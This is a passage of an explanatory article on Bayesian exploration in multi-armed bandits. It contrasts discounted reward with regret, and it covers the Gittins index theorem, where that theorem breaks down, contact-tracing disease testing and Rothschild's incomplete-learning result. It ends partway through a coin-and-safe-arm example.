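# Bayesian exploration under discounted reward, and how it differs from minimising regret

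## What does the agent maximise, and how is that different from minimising regret?

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know, and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines learns a little about a machine with each pull. Exploration means trying an uncertain option to learn about it, and exploitation means taking the option that looks best so far.

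How much an agent (the decision maker, whether a person or a program) should explore depends on its objective. Much of the theory uses one of two objectives. A discounting Bayesian agent values early rewards above later ones and maximises the weighted total, averaged over its own uncertainty about the payoffs. In regret analysis, every step counts equally and the aim is a small shortfall relative to always choosing the best option. These objectives can lead to very different behaviour. A line of algebra shows that the difference does not arise because one approach maximises gains while the other minimises losses.

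### The setting

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. In the simplest version, customers arrive one after another, the shopkeeper shows each one a single advertisement, and the customer buys or does not. The advertisements are the arms. The reward is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, and each arm has a fixed average payoff, here its probability of a sale. The shopkeeper never finds out what a customer would have done with a different advertisement.

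A Bayesian shopkeeper starts with a prior, the probabilities she assigns to the unknown payoffs before seeing any data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the data. If the prior treats every sale probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the expected sale probability after s sales and f failures is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). For example, if advertisement A has made 6 sales in 10 showings, its expected payoff is 7/12, or about 0.58. The expected payoff of advertisement B, which has never run, is 0.50.

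A shopkeeper who cares only about the next customer shows A. This is the myopic (or greedy) policy, which always takes the option with the highest expected immediate reward and gives no value to information. But under the same beliefs, B has a 42% chance of being the better advertisement, and the shopkeeper can find out only by showing it.

Often the shopkeeper also sees something about the customer before choosing, such as age or country. This information is called the context, and a bandit problem with contexts is called a contextual bandit. The best arm may depend on the context. In the standard model, contexts arrive at random, and the agent's choices don't affect which one comes next.

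### Return and regret

Number the steps t = 0, 1, 2, and so on, and write $r_t$ for the reward at step t. Let θ stand for the true state of the world, which in the shop is the list of sale probabilities. Write $\mu^*(\theta)$ for the average payoff of the best arm in that world. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The discounted return is the sum

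$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

A policy prescribes an arm for every possible history of choices and results. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected G, where the expectation covers both the randomness of the results and the agent's prior over θ. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) points out that when γ is low, exploring is rarely worthwhile, because the later rewards it might lead to carry little weight. As γ approaches 1, those rewards carry more weight and exploring is worthwhile more often.

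Cumulative regret over T steps, in a fixed world θ, is

$$R_T(\theta) = T\mu^*(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right].$$

Averaging this over the prior gives the Bayesian regret, $\mathbb{E}[R_T(\theta)]$. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the regret in a fixed world the frequentist regret. They warn against tying either measure to a type of algorithm, since one can judge a Bayesian algorithm by its frequentist regret.

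It is also possible to discount regret. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, define expected discounted regret as

$$D_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\mu^*(\theta) - r_t\right)\right],$$

which turns back into ordinary regret at γ = 1. For γ below 1 the sum splits in two. Nothing the agent does can change $\mu^*(\theta)$, and the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to 1/(1−γ), so

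$$D_\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mu^*(\theta)]}{1-\gamma} - \mathbb{E}[G].$$

The fraction is a constant. Whatever policy minimises discounted regret therefore maximises discounted return, and the reverse.

In a shop with two advertisements and the uniform prior, for instance, the better of the two has an expected sale probability of 2/3, and at γ = 0.97 the constant comes to about 22.2. A shopkeeper who picks an advertisement at random and never changes it expects a return of 16.7, which is the same thing as a discounted regret of 5.6. (Percentages do not carry over, though. Policies that earn 20.0 and 19.8 differ by 1% in return and by about 9% in regret, so it matters which one an experiment reports.)

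The same algebra works for T equally weighted steps. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, note that maximising the expected total reward is equivalent to minimising regret, and Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, start from the same equivalence. The equivalence also holds with contexts, provided the benchmark is the best arm for each context.

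So the disagreement comes from three decisions that writers often conflate, not from the choice between reward and regret. The decisions are how to weight the steps, whether to average over a prior or require good performance in every world, and whether to compute an exact value or a rate of growth.

### Which steps count

The total weight 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to a discounting agent. There is a second way to read it. If a game has a probability of 1−γ of ending after each step, 1/(1−γ) is its expected length. At γ = 0.97 the effective horizon is about 33 steps. Here is how the weight falls, next to an objective that counts 10,000 steps equally:

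| Steps from the start | Share of total weight, γ = 0.97 | Share of total weight, 10,000 equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 26% | 0.1% |
| First 33 | 63% | 0.33% |
| First 100 | 95% | 1% |
| First 150 | 99% | 1.5% |

Guez and colleagues tested their planner on a contextual bandit in which the agent sees a mushroom's attributes and decides whether to eat it. They ran it for 150 steps at γ = 0.97, long enough to cover nearly all the reward that matters under that discount. They contrast this with regret objectives, which depend mostly on the agent's long-term behaviour. Russo and Van Roy make a related criticism of research on bandits with a continuous range of options. That research studies how fast regret grows, which emphasises late stages of learning, when the agent already has an extremely good option and is exploring to find a slightly better one. Their discounted framework emphasises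 the reward the agent gives up early on, while it is still finding a good option.

Good algorithms make most of their mistakes early, but this only slightly reduces the difference between maximising discounted reward and minimising regret. For the best algorithms, regret grows like the logarithm of T, so about half of the regret over a million steps comes after step 1,000. At γ = 0.97, a reward at step 1,000 has a weight of less than one ten-trillionth, so those later mistakes barely affect the discounted total.

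### Averages and guarantees

A Bayes-optimal agent will accept low reward in worlds that its prior makes improbable if it gains enough in the probable ones. A frequentist guarantee has to hold in each world separately, including the improbable ones. One strict version is based only on the worst case. Kaufmann and Garivier cite a result of this type, which states that for any policy on K arms with rewards of 0 or 1, there is some set of reward probabilities for which the regret after T steps is at least $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{KT}$.

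Averaging over a prior is a separate choice from discounting. A Bayesian can weight all steps equally, as the early Bayesian work on bandits did. In 1987, Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* proposed a class of rules for a fixed number T of equally weighted steps and showed that, as T grows, they are asymptotically optimal from both the Bayesian and the frequentist points of view. In that setting, averaging over a prior makes little difference in the long run. Much of the gap between the two literatures must therefore come from how they treat time, and from what taking T to infinity does to an analysis.

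### Exact values and growth rates

For a given prior and γ, the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected discounted return. Every early mistake lowers that return. The growth rate of regret describes only how regret behaves as T goes to infinity, so it does not reflect any loss that stays fixed as T grows.

An agent could choose at random for its first 1,000 steps and then follow an asymptotically optimal rule from scratch. Its regret would have the same leading growth rate as if it had followed the rule from the start, because the random steps add only a constant. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.97, those 1,000 steps carry almost all the weight in the agent's discounted reward.

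The interest in long-run behaviour goes back to Robbins's (1952) *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. Robbins imagined two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for each head, and judged a rule for choosing between them by its long-run loss per toss compared with always using the better coin. Picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose up to 50 cents a toss on average, while repeating a coin after heads and switching after tails loses at most about 17 cents.

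Robbins then showed how to bring the loss per toss to zero in the limit, whatever the two biases. The experimenter fixes in advance an infinite but increasingly sparse set of tosses for each coin. Coin A might get tosses 1, 4, 16, 64 and coin B tosses 2, 8, 32, and so on. On all remaining tosses, the experimenter uses the coin with the better average so far. The scheduled tosses take up a vanishing share of the total, so the loss per toss they cause goes to zero. Because they never stop, each coin's average converges to its true bias.

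This rule follows the principle that every arm must be tried without end. An agent that gives up on an arm after finitely many trials risks having had bad luck with the best arm. If all steps count equally and there is no last step, the loss from that mistake eventually exceeds any finite loss from testing. This argument fails under discounting, because losing 0.1 per step for ever amounts to a present loss of only 0.1/(1−γ), which is 3.3 at γ = 0.97. A small chance of avoiding that loss may not justify the reward given up in another test.

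Robbins's result left open how quickly the loss could vanish. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, their memoir of the statistician, trace the line of work that followed, and its landmark is the lower bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985:

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{R_T(\theta)}{\log T} \;\ge\; \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \frac{\Delta_a}{d_a} .$$

The sum runs over the inferior arms, and $\Delta_a$ is how far the average payoff of arm a falls below the best arm's. The divisor $d_a$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data from arm a distinguish it from an arm whose average payoff equals the best arm's. Regret must grow at least in proportion to $\log T$ because the agent has to pull each inferior arm at least about $\log T / d_a$ times.

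Kaufmann and Garivier give a short modern proof. It compares the original problem with one in which an inferior arm's average payoff is raised to just above that of the current best arm, and every other arm is unchanged. In the altered problem this arm is the right choice, and a good policy would play it almost all the time. Only pulls of this arm can distinguish the two problems, so a policy that does well in both must pull it often enough to tell them apart with near certainty. The certainty required rises with T.

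For two coins that land heads 50% and 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02, so the formula gives roughly 49 × log T pulls of the worse coin, or about 450 pulls in 10,000 tosses. The theorem is asymptotic, so 450 is only a guide, but it is more than ten times the effective horizon of an agent with γ = 0.97, which is about 33 tosses. The agent cannot reliably tell these coins apart in 33 tosses, and has little reason to try.

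The theorem covers only policies whose regret, in every world, grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Some condition like this is unavoidable, since an agent that always plays the first arm has no regret in worlds where that arm is best. The Bayes-optimal policy of a discounting agent can also fail the condition, because it may settle permanently on an inferior arm (incomplete learning), and its cumulative regret then grows in proportion to T. Such a policy fails by the standards of regret analysis, but it can still be the best policy under the discounted objective.

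### Two traditions and two popular rules

The Bayesian approach is the older one. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, traces it back to William Thompson, who in 1933 proposed using Bayes' rule to allocate two medical treatments so that fewer patients would receive the worse one. In the 1950s Bradt and colleagues studied the problem with a known prior and a fixed number of observations. They found that when one of two arms has a known payoff, the agent should try the unknown arm as long as that payoff is no higher than a critical value, which depends on the posterior and the number of observations left.

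Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming, then treated the infinite discounted version, in which the critical value depends only on the posterior because a discounting agent has the same effective horizon at every step. John Gittins and David Jones later proved that a critical value of this kind, the Gittins index, solves the discounted problem for any collection of independent arms.

Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, describes the resulting split in the bandit literature. Bayesian researchers compute or approximate the optimal policy by dynamic programming, while those following Lai and Robbins study simple rules and prove bounds on their regret. The separation was never complete because, according to Kaufmann and Garivier, Gittins's work prompted the interest in index rules, and approximations to the Gittins index contributed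 to the line of research that includes Lai and Robbins's 1985 paper.

Thompson sampling is one of two simple rules that come up often in this literature. The agent draws one possible world at random from its posterior, takes the action that is best in that world, updates on the result and repeats. It therefore plays each arm with the probability, under its posterior, that the arm is best. The shopkeeper above, with 6 sales in 10 showings of A and no data on B, would show B to the next customer with probability 42%.

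An agent that follows an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule plays the arm with the highest plausible average reward. In a common version, this value is the arm's average reward so far plus $\sqrt{2\ln t / n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has played the arm. The second term shrinks as the agent plays the arm and grows slowly when it plays others, so the agent never abandons any arm permanently. Lai and Robbins introduced the first UCB rule along with their bound, and its regret matches the bound as T grows.

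Neither recipe contains γ. An agent that follows one of them explores exactly as much when 33 steps matter as when a million do.

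## When is an uncertain option worth trying?

An agent that discounts future reward should try an uncertain option when the discounted reward it expects to gain from what it learns exceeds the reward it expects to give up by trying it. Thompson sampling and UCB rules don't compute that gain. A Bayesian agent can compute it by treating its beliefs as the state, which changes from step to step.

### Beliefs as states

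In an ordinary planning problem, the planner knows how the world responds to each action. A bandit agent doesn't know the payoffs, but it knows how each result will change its beliefs. The shopkeeper with the uniform prior can describe her belief about an advertisement with two numbers, α (one plus the number of sales) and β (one plus the number of failures). She expects a sale with probability m = α/(α+β). A sale raises α by one, and a failure raises β by one. The numbers for the advertisements she didn't show stay the same.

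The full list of these pairs is therefore the state of a Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. Nothing about this process is unknown. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, where the arms are medical treatments, write out its Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. With $x_i$ for the pair belonging to arm i, $x_i^+$ for that pair after a success and $x_i^-$ for the pair after a failure, the equation is

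$$V(x_1,\dots,x_K)=\max_i\Big\{m_i+\gamma\big[m_i\,V(\dots,x_i^{+},\dots)+(1-m_i)\,V(\dots,x_i^{-},\dots)\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the expected reward now, and the bracket is the expected value of the beliefs the agent will hold next. A myopic agent ignores the bracket. An agent that includes it doesn't need a separate bonus for exploring, because the value of those future beliefs already accounts for what the agent learns from a trial.

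The bracket can favour an uncertain arm because the result of a trial can change later choices, even though the trial leaves the arm's expected payoff unchanged on average. The expected payoff of the untried advertisement B goes from 1/2 to 2/3 after a sale and to 1/3 after a failure, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose the shopkeeper shows B once, keeps it for good if it sells, and otherwise goes back for good to advertisement A, with its expected payoff of 7/12. Her later customers then bring in 0.625 each on average (halfway between 2/3 and 7/12), which is 0.042 more than with A. On the trial, B's expected payoff is 0.083 lower than A's. All later steps together have a weight of γ/(1−γ), compared with 1 for the trial, so this plan beats showing A for ever whenever γ is above 2/3. Plans that go on learning after the first trial can do better still.

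Solving the Bellman equation directly works for very small problems, but the number of joint beliefs grows rapidly as arms are added. For three treatments, γ = 0.9 and a look-ahead of 100 patients, a formula from Villar and colleagues gives about 1.1 billion calculations. At γ = 0.99 they look 750 patients ahead, and the same formula gives about 240 trillion.

### One trial that settles everything

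One simple case can be solved by hand. A safe arm gives a reward of s at every step. A new arm either gives 1 at every step, with probability p, or gives 0 at every step, and one trial reveals which.

The agent can be in only three states of belief. If it knows the new arm is good, it plays that arm for ever, which is worth 1/(1−γ). If it knows the new arm is bad, it plays the safe arm for ever, which is worth s/(1−γ). If it doesn't know, it can decline or try. Declining teaches it nothing, so an agent that rightly declines now faces the same choice at the next step and rightly declines again. That is also worth s/(1−γ). Trying is worth

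$$p+\gamma\left[p\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{s}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Multiply both values by 1−γ, and trying is at least as good as declining when p + γ(1−p)s ≥ s, or

$$s\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

| γ | Effective horizon | Highest s worth risking, p = 0.1 | Highest s worth risking, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
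| 0.99 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

At γ = 0 the rule is the myopic one. As γ approaches 1 the threshold approaches 1, so a sufficiently patient agent gives up almost any safe income for one look at a long shot. The same condition can be rearranged as

$$s-p\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;p\,(1-s).$$

The left side is the expected reward the agent gives up in the trial. The right side is the probability that the new arm is good, times the improvement per step if it is, times the total weight of all later steps.

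With p = 0.1, s = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain option lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.5. The expected discounted gain afterwards is only 9 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the agent should decline. Declining forever is worth 6.00, compared with 5.86 for trying.

Minimising undiscounted regret leads to a different choice. Trying the new arm once loses 0.6 if the arm is bad, which has probability 0.9, so the expected regret is 0.54, with no further regret after the trial. Never trying it loses 0.4 a step, but only if the arm is good, so the expected regret is 0.04 a step. That adds up to 0.52 after 13 steps and 0.56 after 14. From the 14th step on, the trial has lower expected regret, and the gap grows without limit.

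Both calculations are right. At γ = 0.9, never trying the uncertain arm gives a discounted regret of 0.04 × 10 = 0.40, which is less than the 0.54 from trying it. This agrees with the discounted reward calculation, as it must, because maximising discounted reward is equivalent to minimising discounted regret. The agent switches to trying the arm when its effective horizon passes 13.5 steps, at a γ of about 0.926. An agent with γ = 0.9 should accept that it will miss a much better arm in one case out of ten.

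### A price for each arm

Most arms don't reveal themselves in one trial. An advertisement that fails three times running may still be a good one, so the agent has to decide after every result whether to go on. Here is a way to put a number on such an arm. A casino lets a gambler play it for a fixed fee per play, and the gambler may stop for good at any time. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, defines the fair charge as the highest fee at which the gambler would still agree to play at least once. That fair charge is the Gittins index. In a formula, for an arm in belief state x,

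$$g(x)=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}.$$

Here τ is a stopping time, a rule for when to quit that uses only the results so far. The numerator is the discounted reward up to τ, and the denominator is the discounted time up to τ. The best rule is to stop when the arm's index first falls below its starting value. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* (2026) instead defines the index as the smallest charge at which the player is indifferent between withdrawing and continuing.

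The index is also the reward from a safe arm that would leave the agent indifferent between the two, so the threshold in the one-trial example was the Gittins index of the new arm. The formula gives the same value. The best plan in that example is to play the new arm once and continue only if it gives a reward. This plan has an expected discounted reward of p/(1−γ) and an expected discounted time of 1 + γp/(1−γ), and their ratio is p/(1−γ(1−p)).

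For arms that pay 1 or 0 with an unknown probability and a uniform prior, Weber gives a table for γ = 0.9, and Villar and colleagues give one for γ = 0.99. Some of their values:

| Results so far | Expected payoff | Index, γ = 0.9 | Index, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.703 | 0.870 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.50 | 0.635 | 0.784 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.50 | 0.558 | 0.650 |
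| 1 failure | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| 2 failures | 0.25 | 0.380 | 0.567 |
| 3 failures | 0.20 | 0.302 | 0.470 |

*The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) splits the index into the expected immediate reward and a learning component, an amount added for uncertainty that further plays could resolve. For an untried arm at γ = 0.9, the learning component is 0.20. After five successes and five failures it falls to 0.06, though the expected reward is unchanged. Unlike the extra term in a UCB rule, it doesn't grow while the agent plays other arms.

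The table also shows when to try a new arm and when to drop it. If a safe arm pays 0.6, both agents should try a new arm. The agent with γ = 0.9 should drop it if the first trial fails, because its value in the table is then 0.500, which is below 0.6. The agent with γ = 0.99 should try it a second time, and drop it if that trial fails too.

At γ = 0.9, advertisement A has an index of 0.640 and the untried B has 0.703, so the shopkeeper should show B. At γ = 0.5, B's index is only 0.56, which is below even A's expected payoff, so she should stay with A.

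Weber points out a closer pair at γ = 0.9. One drug has 1 success and 2 failures, for an expected success rate of 0.40 and an index of 0.5163. Another has 5 successes and 6 failures, for an expected rate of 0.46 and an index of 0.5156. The drug with the lower expected rate should go to the next patient. (Weber's slide has 0.43 and 0.47 for the two rates because it counts the prior twice. The indices are right, and so is the conclusion.)

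### Why playing the highest index is optimal

According to the Gittins index theorem, an agent maximises its expected discounted return by always playing the arm with the highest index. John Gittins and David Jones presented the theorem at a meeting in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974. Weber repeats a story from the mathematician Peter Whittle, in which one eminent researcher asks another what he would say if told that somebody had solved the multi-armed bandit problem. The other replies that the problem is "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

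Surprisingly, an arm's index doesn't depend on the other arms. For the three-treatment trial with a look-ahead of 100 patients, this reduces the number of calculations from about 1.1 billion to about 4,900, and adding a fourth treatment requires no more. Villar and colleagues note that the same table of indices can be used for every trial and that new treatments can be added during a trial.

The theorem has many proofs, and the easiest to follow comes from *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992). Suppose the casino now charges a fee on every arm, and each fee starts at the arm's index. Whenever bad results push an arm's index below its fee, the casino cuts the fee to the new index. It never raises a fee. Weber calls this fee the prevailing charge.

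The fee on each arm in this casino is always high enough that a gambler can at best break even on it on average, and switching between arms doesn't help. So for every policy, the expected discounted reward is no more than the expected discounted fees.

The gambler pays the highest discounted total in fees by always playing the arm with the highest current fee. This is because early payments have more weight, the fees on each arm never rise, and their sequence depends on that arm's own results, not on when the gambler plays it. In Weber's example, the fees on one arm are 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and on the other 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. The gambler pays the most by paying them in the order 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2.

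A gambler who always plays the arm with the highest index pays the fees in that order. This gambler also breaks even, because staying with an arm until its fee drops recovers the fee. Someone who leaves after a run of good results gives up an arm that has become worth more than its fee. The index policy's reward therefore equals the highest possible total of fees. No other policy's reward can exceed its own fees, so no policy earns more.

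### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

The expected improvement from one more trial is a simpler measure of the value of information, but it cannot always replace the index. *The Gittins Index*, a tutorial by Scully and Terenin (2025), shows this with the Pandora's box problem, which comes from the economist Martin Weitzman. In this problem, an agent pays to open boxes, can stop at any time, and keeps only the best prize it has found.

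Suppose the agent has a prize of 10 and can pay 1 each to open two more boxes, but can keep only one prize. One box holds 14 with probability 1/2, the other holds 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one box, it should choose the 14 box, which brings its expected total to 11, against 10.6 for the 18 box. If it can open both, it should start with the 18 box and open the other only if the first is empty, which gives 11.4, against 11.3 for the reverse order.

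The Gittins index puts the boxes in the right order. A box's index g is the prize in hand at which opening the box stops being worthwhile. For the 14 box, ½(14 − g) = 1, so g = 12. For the 18 box, ⅕(18 − g) = 1, so g = 13, and the agent should open that one first. One-step look-ahead loses only 0.1 here, but Scully and Terenin cite other instances in which the gap between it and the best policy is arbitrarily large.

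Their proof of the theorem also gives the value of playing optimally, which the boxes can be used to check. Each closed box counts as the smaller of its prize and its index, so the 14 box counts as 12 or 0 and the 18 box as 13 or 0. The value is the expected maximum of these and the 10 in hand, which is 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10) = 11.4. In general, each arm counts as the lowest index it reaches on its way to the end of the game, which is the same running minimum as Weber's prevailing charge. Scully and Terenin apply this result to discounted bandits by replacing the discount factor with the equivalent chance that the game ends.

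They also claim, more broadly, that comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent sure one is a good way to design decision rules even where the theorem doesn't hold. Their examples are Bayesian optimisation (choosing costly experiments to find the best setting of something) and reducing long waits in queues. The rules in those cases are supported by good performance in experiments, or by guarantees weaker than exact optimality.

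### Computing the index

The index has a reputation for being hard to compute, and Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, argues that for common kinds of reward it no longer deserves it. The method is to guess the pay λ of a safe arm and solve the problem of choosing between that arm and the uncertain one. For an arm that pays 1 or 0, the advantage of having the uncertain arm available is

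$$V(\alpha,\beta)=\max\big\{\,m-\lambda+\gamma\,[\,m\,V(\alpha+1,\beta)+(1-m)\,V(\alpha,\beta+1)\,],\;0\,\big\}.$$

If V is above zero, the uncertain arm is worth more than λ, and the next guess is higher. If V is zero, the next guess is lower. Each round halves the interval containing the index, so 14 rounds narrow it from a width of 1 to less than 0.0001.

The recursion would run forever, so Edwards stops it after N further plays and assumes that the agent learns nothing more after that. This introduces little error. If the agent has already moved to the safe arm, the assumption is exactly true, and if it is still playing the uncertain arm after N plays, it knows that arm's payoff well. With N = 200, computing the index for 5,151 belief states to four decimal places took just over four minutes on one processor. Small errors in the index matter little, because they change the choice only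 between arms with nearly equal indices.

The index takes more work to compute when rewards follow a bell curve, because the possible beliefs form a continuum. But shifting such an arm's average reward shifts its index by the same amount, so one list of values is enough for a given γ. Edwards published software for both cases. The recursion must look further ahead as γ approaches 1, where approximate formulas are an alternative. Scully and Terenin consider arms with continuous, high-dimensional states an open problem.

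### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires that the arms are independent, that each arm changes only when the agent pulls it, that the agent pulls one arm per step, and that discounting is geometric (with weights $\gamma^t$). If any one of these conditions is missing, the index rule can fail to be optimal, even in small examples.

The index policy can be suboptimal when arms are not independent. In the earlier example, the safe arm pays 0.6, the new arm has a 10% chance of being good and paying 1, and γ = 0.9. Suppose we add an arm that pays 0.59 if the new arm is good and 0.58 if it isn't. Its index can't be above 0.59, so the index policy always plays the safe arm and earns 6.00. But playing the added arm once reveals whether the new arm is good and loses only about 0.02 in expected reward on that play, so an agent that starts with it can expect 6.34. When arms are correlated, an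 arm can be worth playing for what it reveals about the others, and an index computed from that arm alone leaves this out.

In restless bandits, arms can change while the agent isn't playing them, so the agent can lose a reward by waiting. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 once, whenever the agent first plays it, and another gives 0.9 once, but only at the first step. The index policy plays the first arm first and gets a total of 1. Playing the second arm first and then the other gives a discounted total of 1.8 at γ = 0.9. Whittle proposed a generalisation of the index for such problems, which often performs well but isn't optimal in general.

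The index policy can also be suboptimal when it plays two arms per step. Suppose γ = 0.9, two arms each give a reward of 0.5 once, and a third arm gives nothing on its first play and 1 on its second. The third arm has an index of 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the index policy plays the other two first and earns 1.81 in total. Starting with the third arm and one of the others earns 1.85. With one play per step, only the order of the fees mattered, but with two, it also matters that the third arm's two plays can't happen in the same step.

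Geometric discounting, the least obvious of the conditions, makes the future look the same from every step, so an arm's index doesn't change while the agent tries other arms. With a fixed last step the index does change, because less time remains to use what the agent learns from a trial. Suppose there are just two steps with equal weight. The first arm either always gives a reward of 1 or never does, with equal probability. The second always gives 1 with probability 2/7 and otherwise gives 1 half the time. The agent should begin with the first arm, for an expected total of 1.32 against 1.29. Now add a safe arm that always gives 0.65. The agent should then begin with the second arm, for an expected total of 1.34, against 1.33 for the first arm and 1.30 for the safe one. No rule that scores each arm separately can reproduce this reversal. Villar and colleagues handle a trial of fixed length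 by including the time remaining in each arm's state, which makes the problem a restless bandit.

There must also be only one way to play each arm. Scully and Terenin discuss a version of Pandora's box in which the agent may take a box without opening it first. The agent can then use the same box in two ways, and which is better can depend on the other boxes. When these conditions don't hold, the belief-state Bellman equation still defines the best policy, but an agent generally has to approximate that policy by planning over its future beliefs.

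### Testing for disease along a network

Contagious infections break the independence condition, because a positive test makes it more likely that the person's partners are infected. In *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing*, Choo, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a version of the problem in which an index still works.

In their model, the nodes of a network are people and the links are sexual contacts. At each step a health worker tests one person and earns a reward of 1 for a positive result. After the first person in each connected group, the worker may test only contacts of people already tested, as in contact tracing. The model discounts later rewards because early diagnosis helps the patient and limits transmission, and because funding may suddenly stop.

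If the network has no loops, the branches leading away from a person are independent of each other once the worker knows that person's status. Testing someone then amounts to using up one arm and opening a new arm for each of their untested contacts. Mathematicians had already proved that an index policy is optimal for such branching bandits, where an arm's index must account for the arms it may open up. Choo and colleagues added a fast way to compute that index. On networks with loops, they compute it by ignoring enough links to remove the loops, and the policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

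They compared their index policy with random testing, with a greedy rule that always tests the person most likely to be infected, and with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. On artificial loop-free networks of 10 people, small enough to solve exactly, the index policy matched the optimum. On artificial networks of 50 and 100 people, it found more cases than the alternatives at every point in the testing. Its lead over the greedy rule shrank as they added links to loop-free networks of 50 people.

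A more realistic test used a public dataset on sexual contacts and five infections, with γ = 0.99. In the HIV simulation, with 302 people, the index policy had found nearly all the infected people when half the population had been tested, while the other methods had found about 80%. The network has 351 links in 65 separate groups and contains many loops, so the index calculation has to ignore 114 links, almost a third. The policy did well even though it has no guarantee on such a network.

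The HIV result comes from a simulation, though. Choo and colleagues fitted a model of infection to the data, then drew each person's status at random from that model. Every policy that uses probabilities could use the same model, so the comparison measures how well each policy plans when its beliefs are correct. It doesn't measure what happens when the fitted model is wrong, or when the health worker knows only some of the contacts. The method also assumes that the network is known and fixed.

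## Can the best policy settle on the wrong option for good?

It can. The policy with the highest expected discounted return always plays the arm with the highest Gittins index, so it drops an arm once bad results push that arm's index below a rival's. The agent learns nothing about the dropped arm while it plays the rival, so the dropped arm's index stays the same. If the rival's index never falls that low, the agent never goes back, even if the dropped arm is better. This is called incomplete learning.

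### Rothschild's theorems

The economist Michael Rothschild proved the result in 1974, in a paper about a store that doesn't know how many customers would buy at each price it could charge, so each price is an arm. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) summarise his two theorems in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*. With probability 1, the optimal policy eventually settles on a single arm, and with positive probability that arm is not the best one. According to the American Economic Association's *Michael Rothschild, Distinguished Fellow 2005*, a firm may therefore experiment optimally, end up charging the "wrong" price and never learn from its mistakes. Two stores with identical customers and beliefs could charge different prices for ever because one had bad luck with the better price.

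The way the index behaves explains both theorems. Write m for an arm's expected payoff and σ for the standard deviation of the agent's belief about its average payoff. Then the index g satisfies

$$m\;\le\;g\;\le\;m+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{2}.$$

The upper bound comes from a hypothetical arm whose average payoff the agent learns exactly after one play. A real arm with the same belief is worth no more than this hypothetical one, and knowing the exact average payoff adds at most σ/2 to the expected reward of each later step.

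As the agent keeps playing an arm, σ shrinks to zero and the index approaches the arm's true average payoff. The agent can keep playing two arms forever only if their true payoffs are equal, which has probability zero when the prior is spread smoothly over the possible payoffs. The agent therefore eventually plays only one arm.

The best policy can settle on the wrong option because it may never retry one that failed early. At γ = 0.9 with uniform priors, an untried advertisement has an index of 0.703, and one that failed on its only showing has an index of 0.500. Suppose advertisement B would sell to 70% of customers and A to 60%, and the shopkeeper happens to show B first. In 30% of cases B fails, and she turns to A. If she keeps showing A, its index will approach 0.60. With positive probability, it never drops to 0.500 on the way, and she never shows B again.

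*Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended the result to a general class of bandit problems in which the agent's beliefs about an arm change only when it plays that arm.

### A coin and a safe arm

A simple example can be solved exactly to show how often this happens. At each step, an agent chooses between flipping a coin and taking a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.5. The coin gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It wins with probability either 0.7 or 0.3, and the agent initially thinks the two are equally likely.

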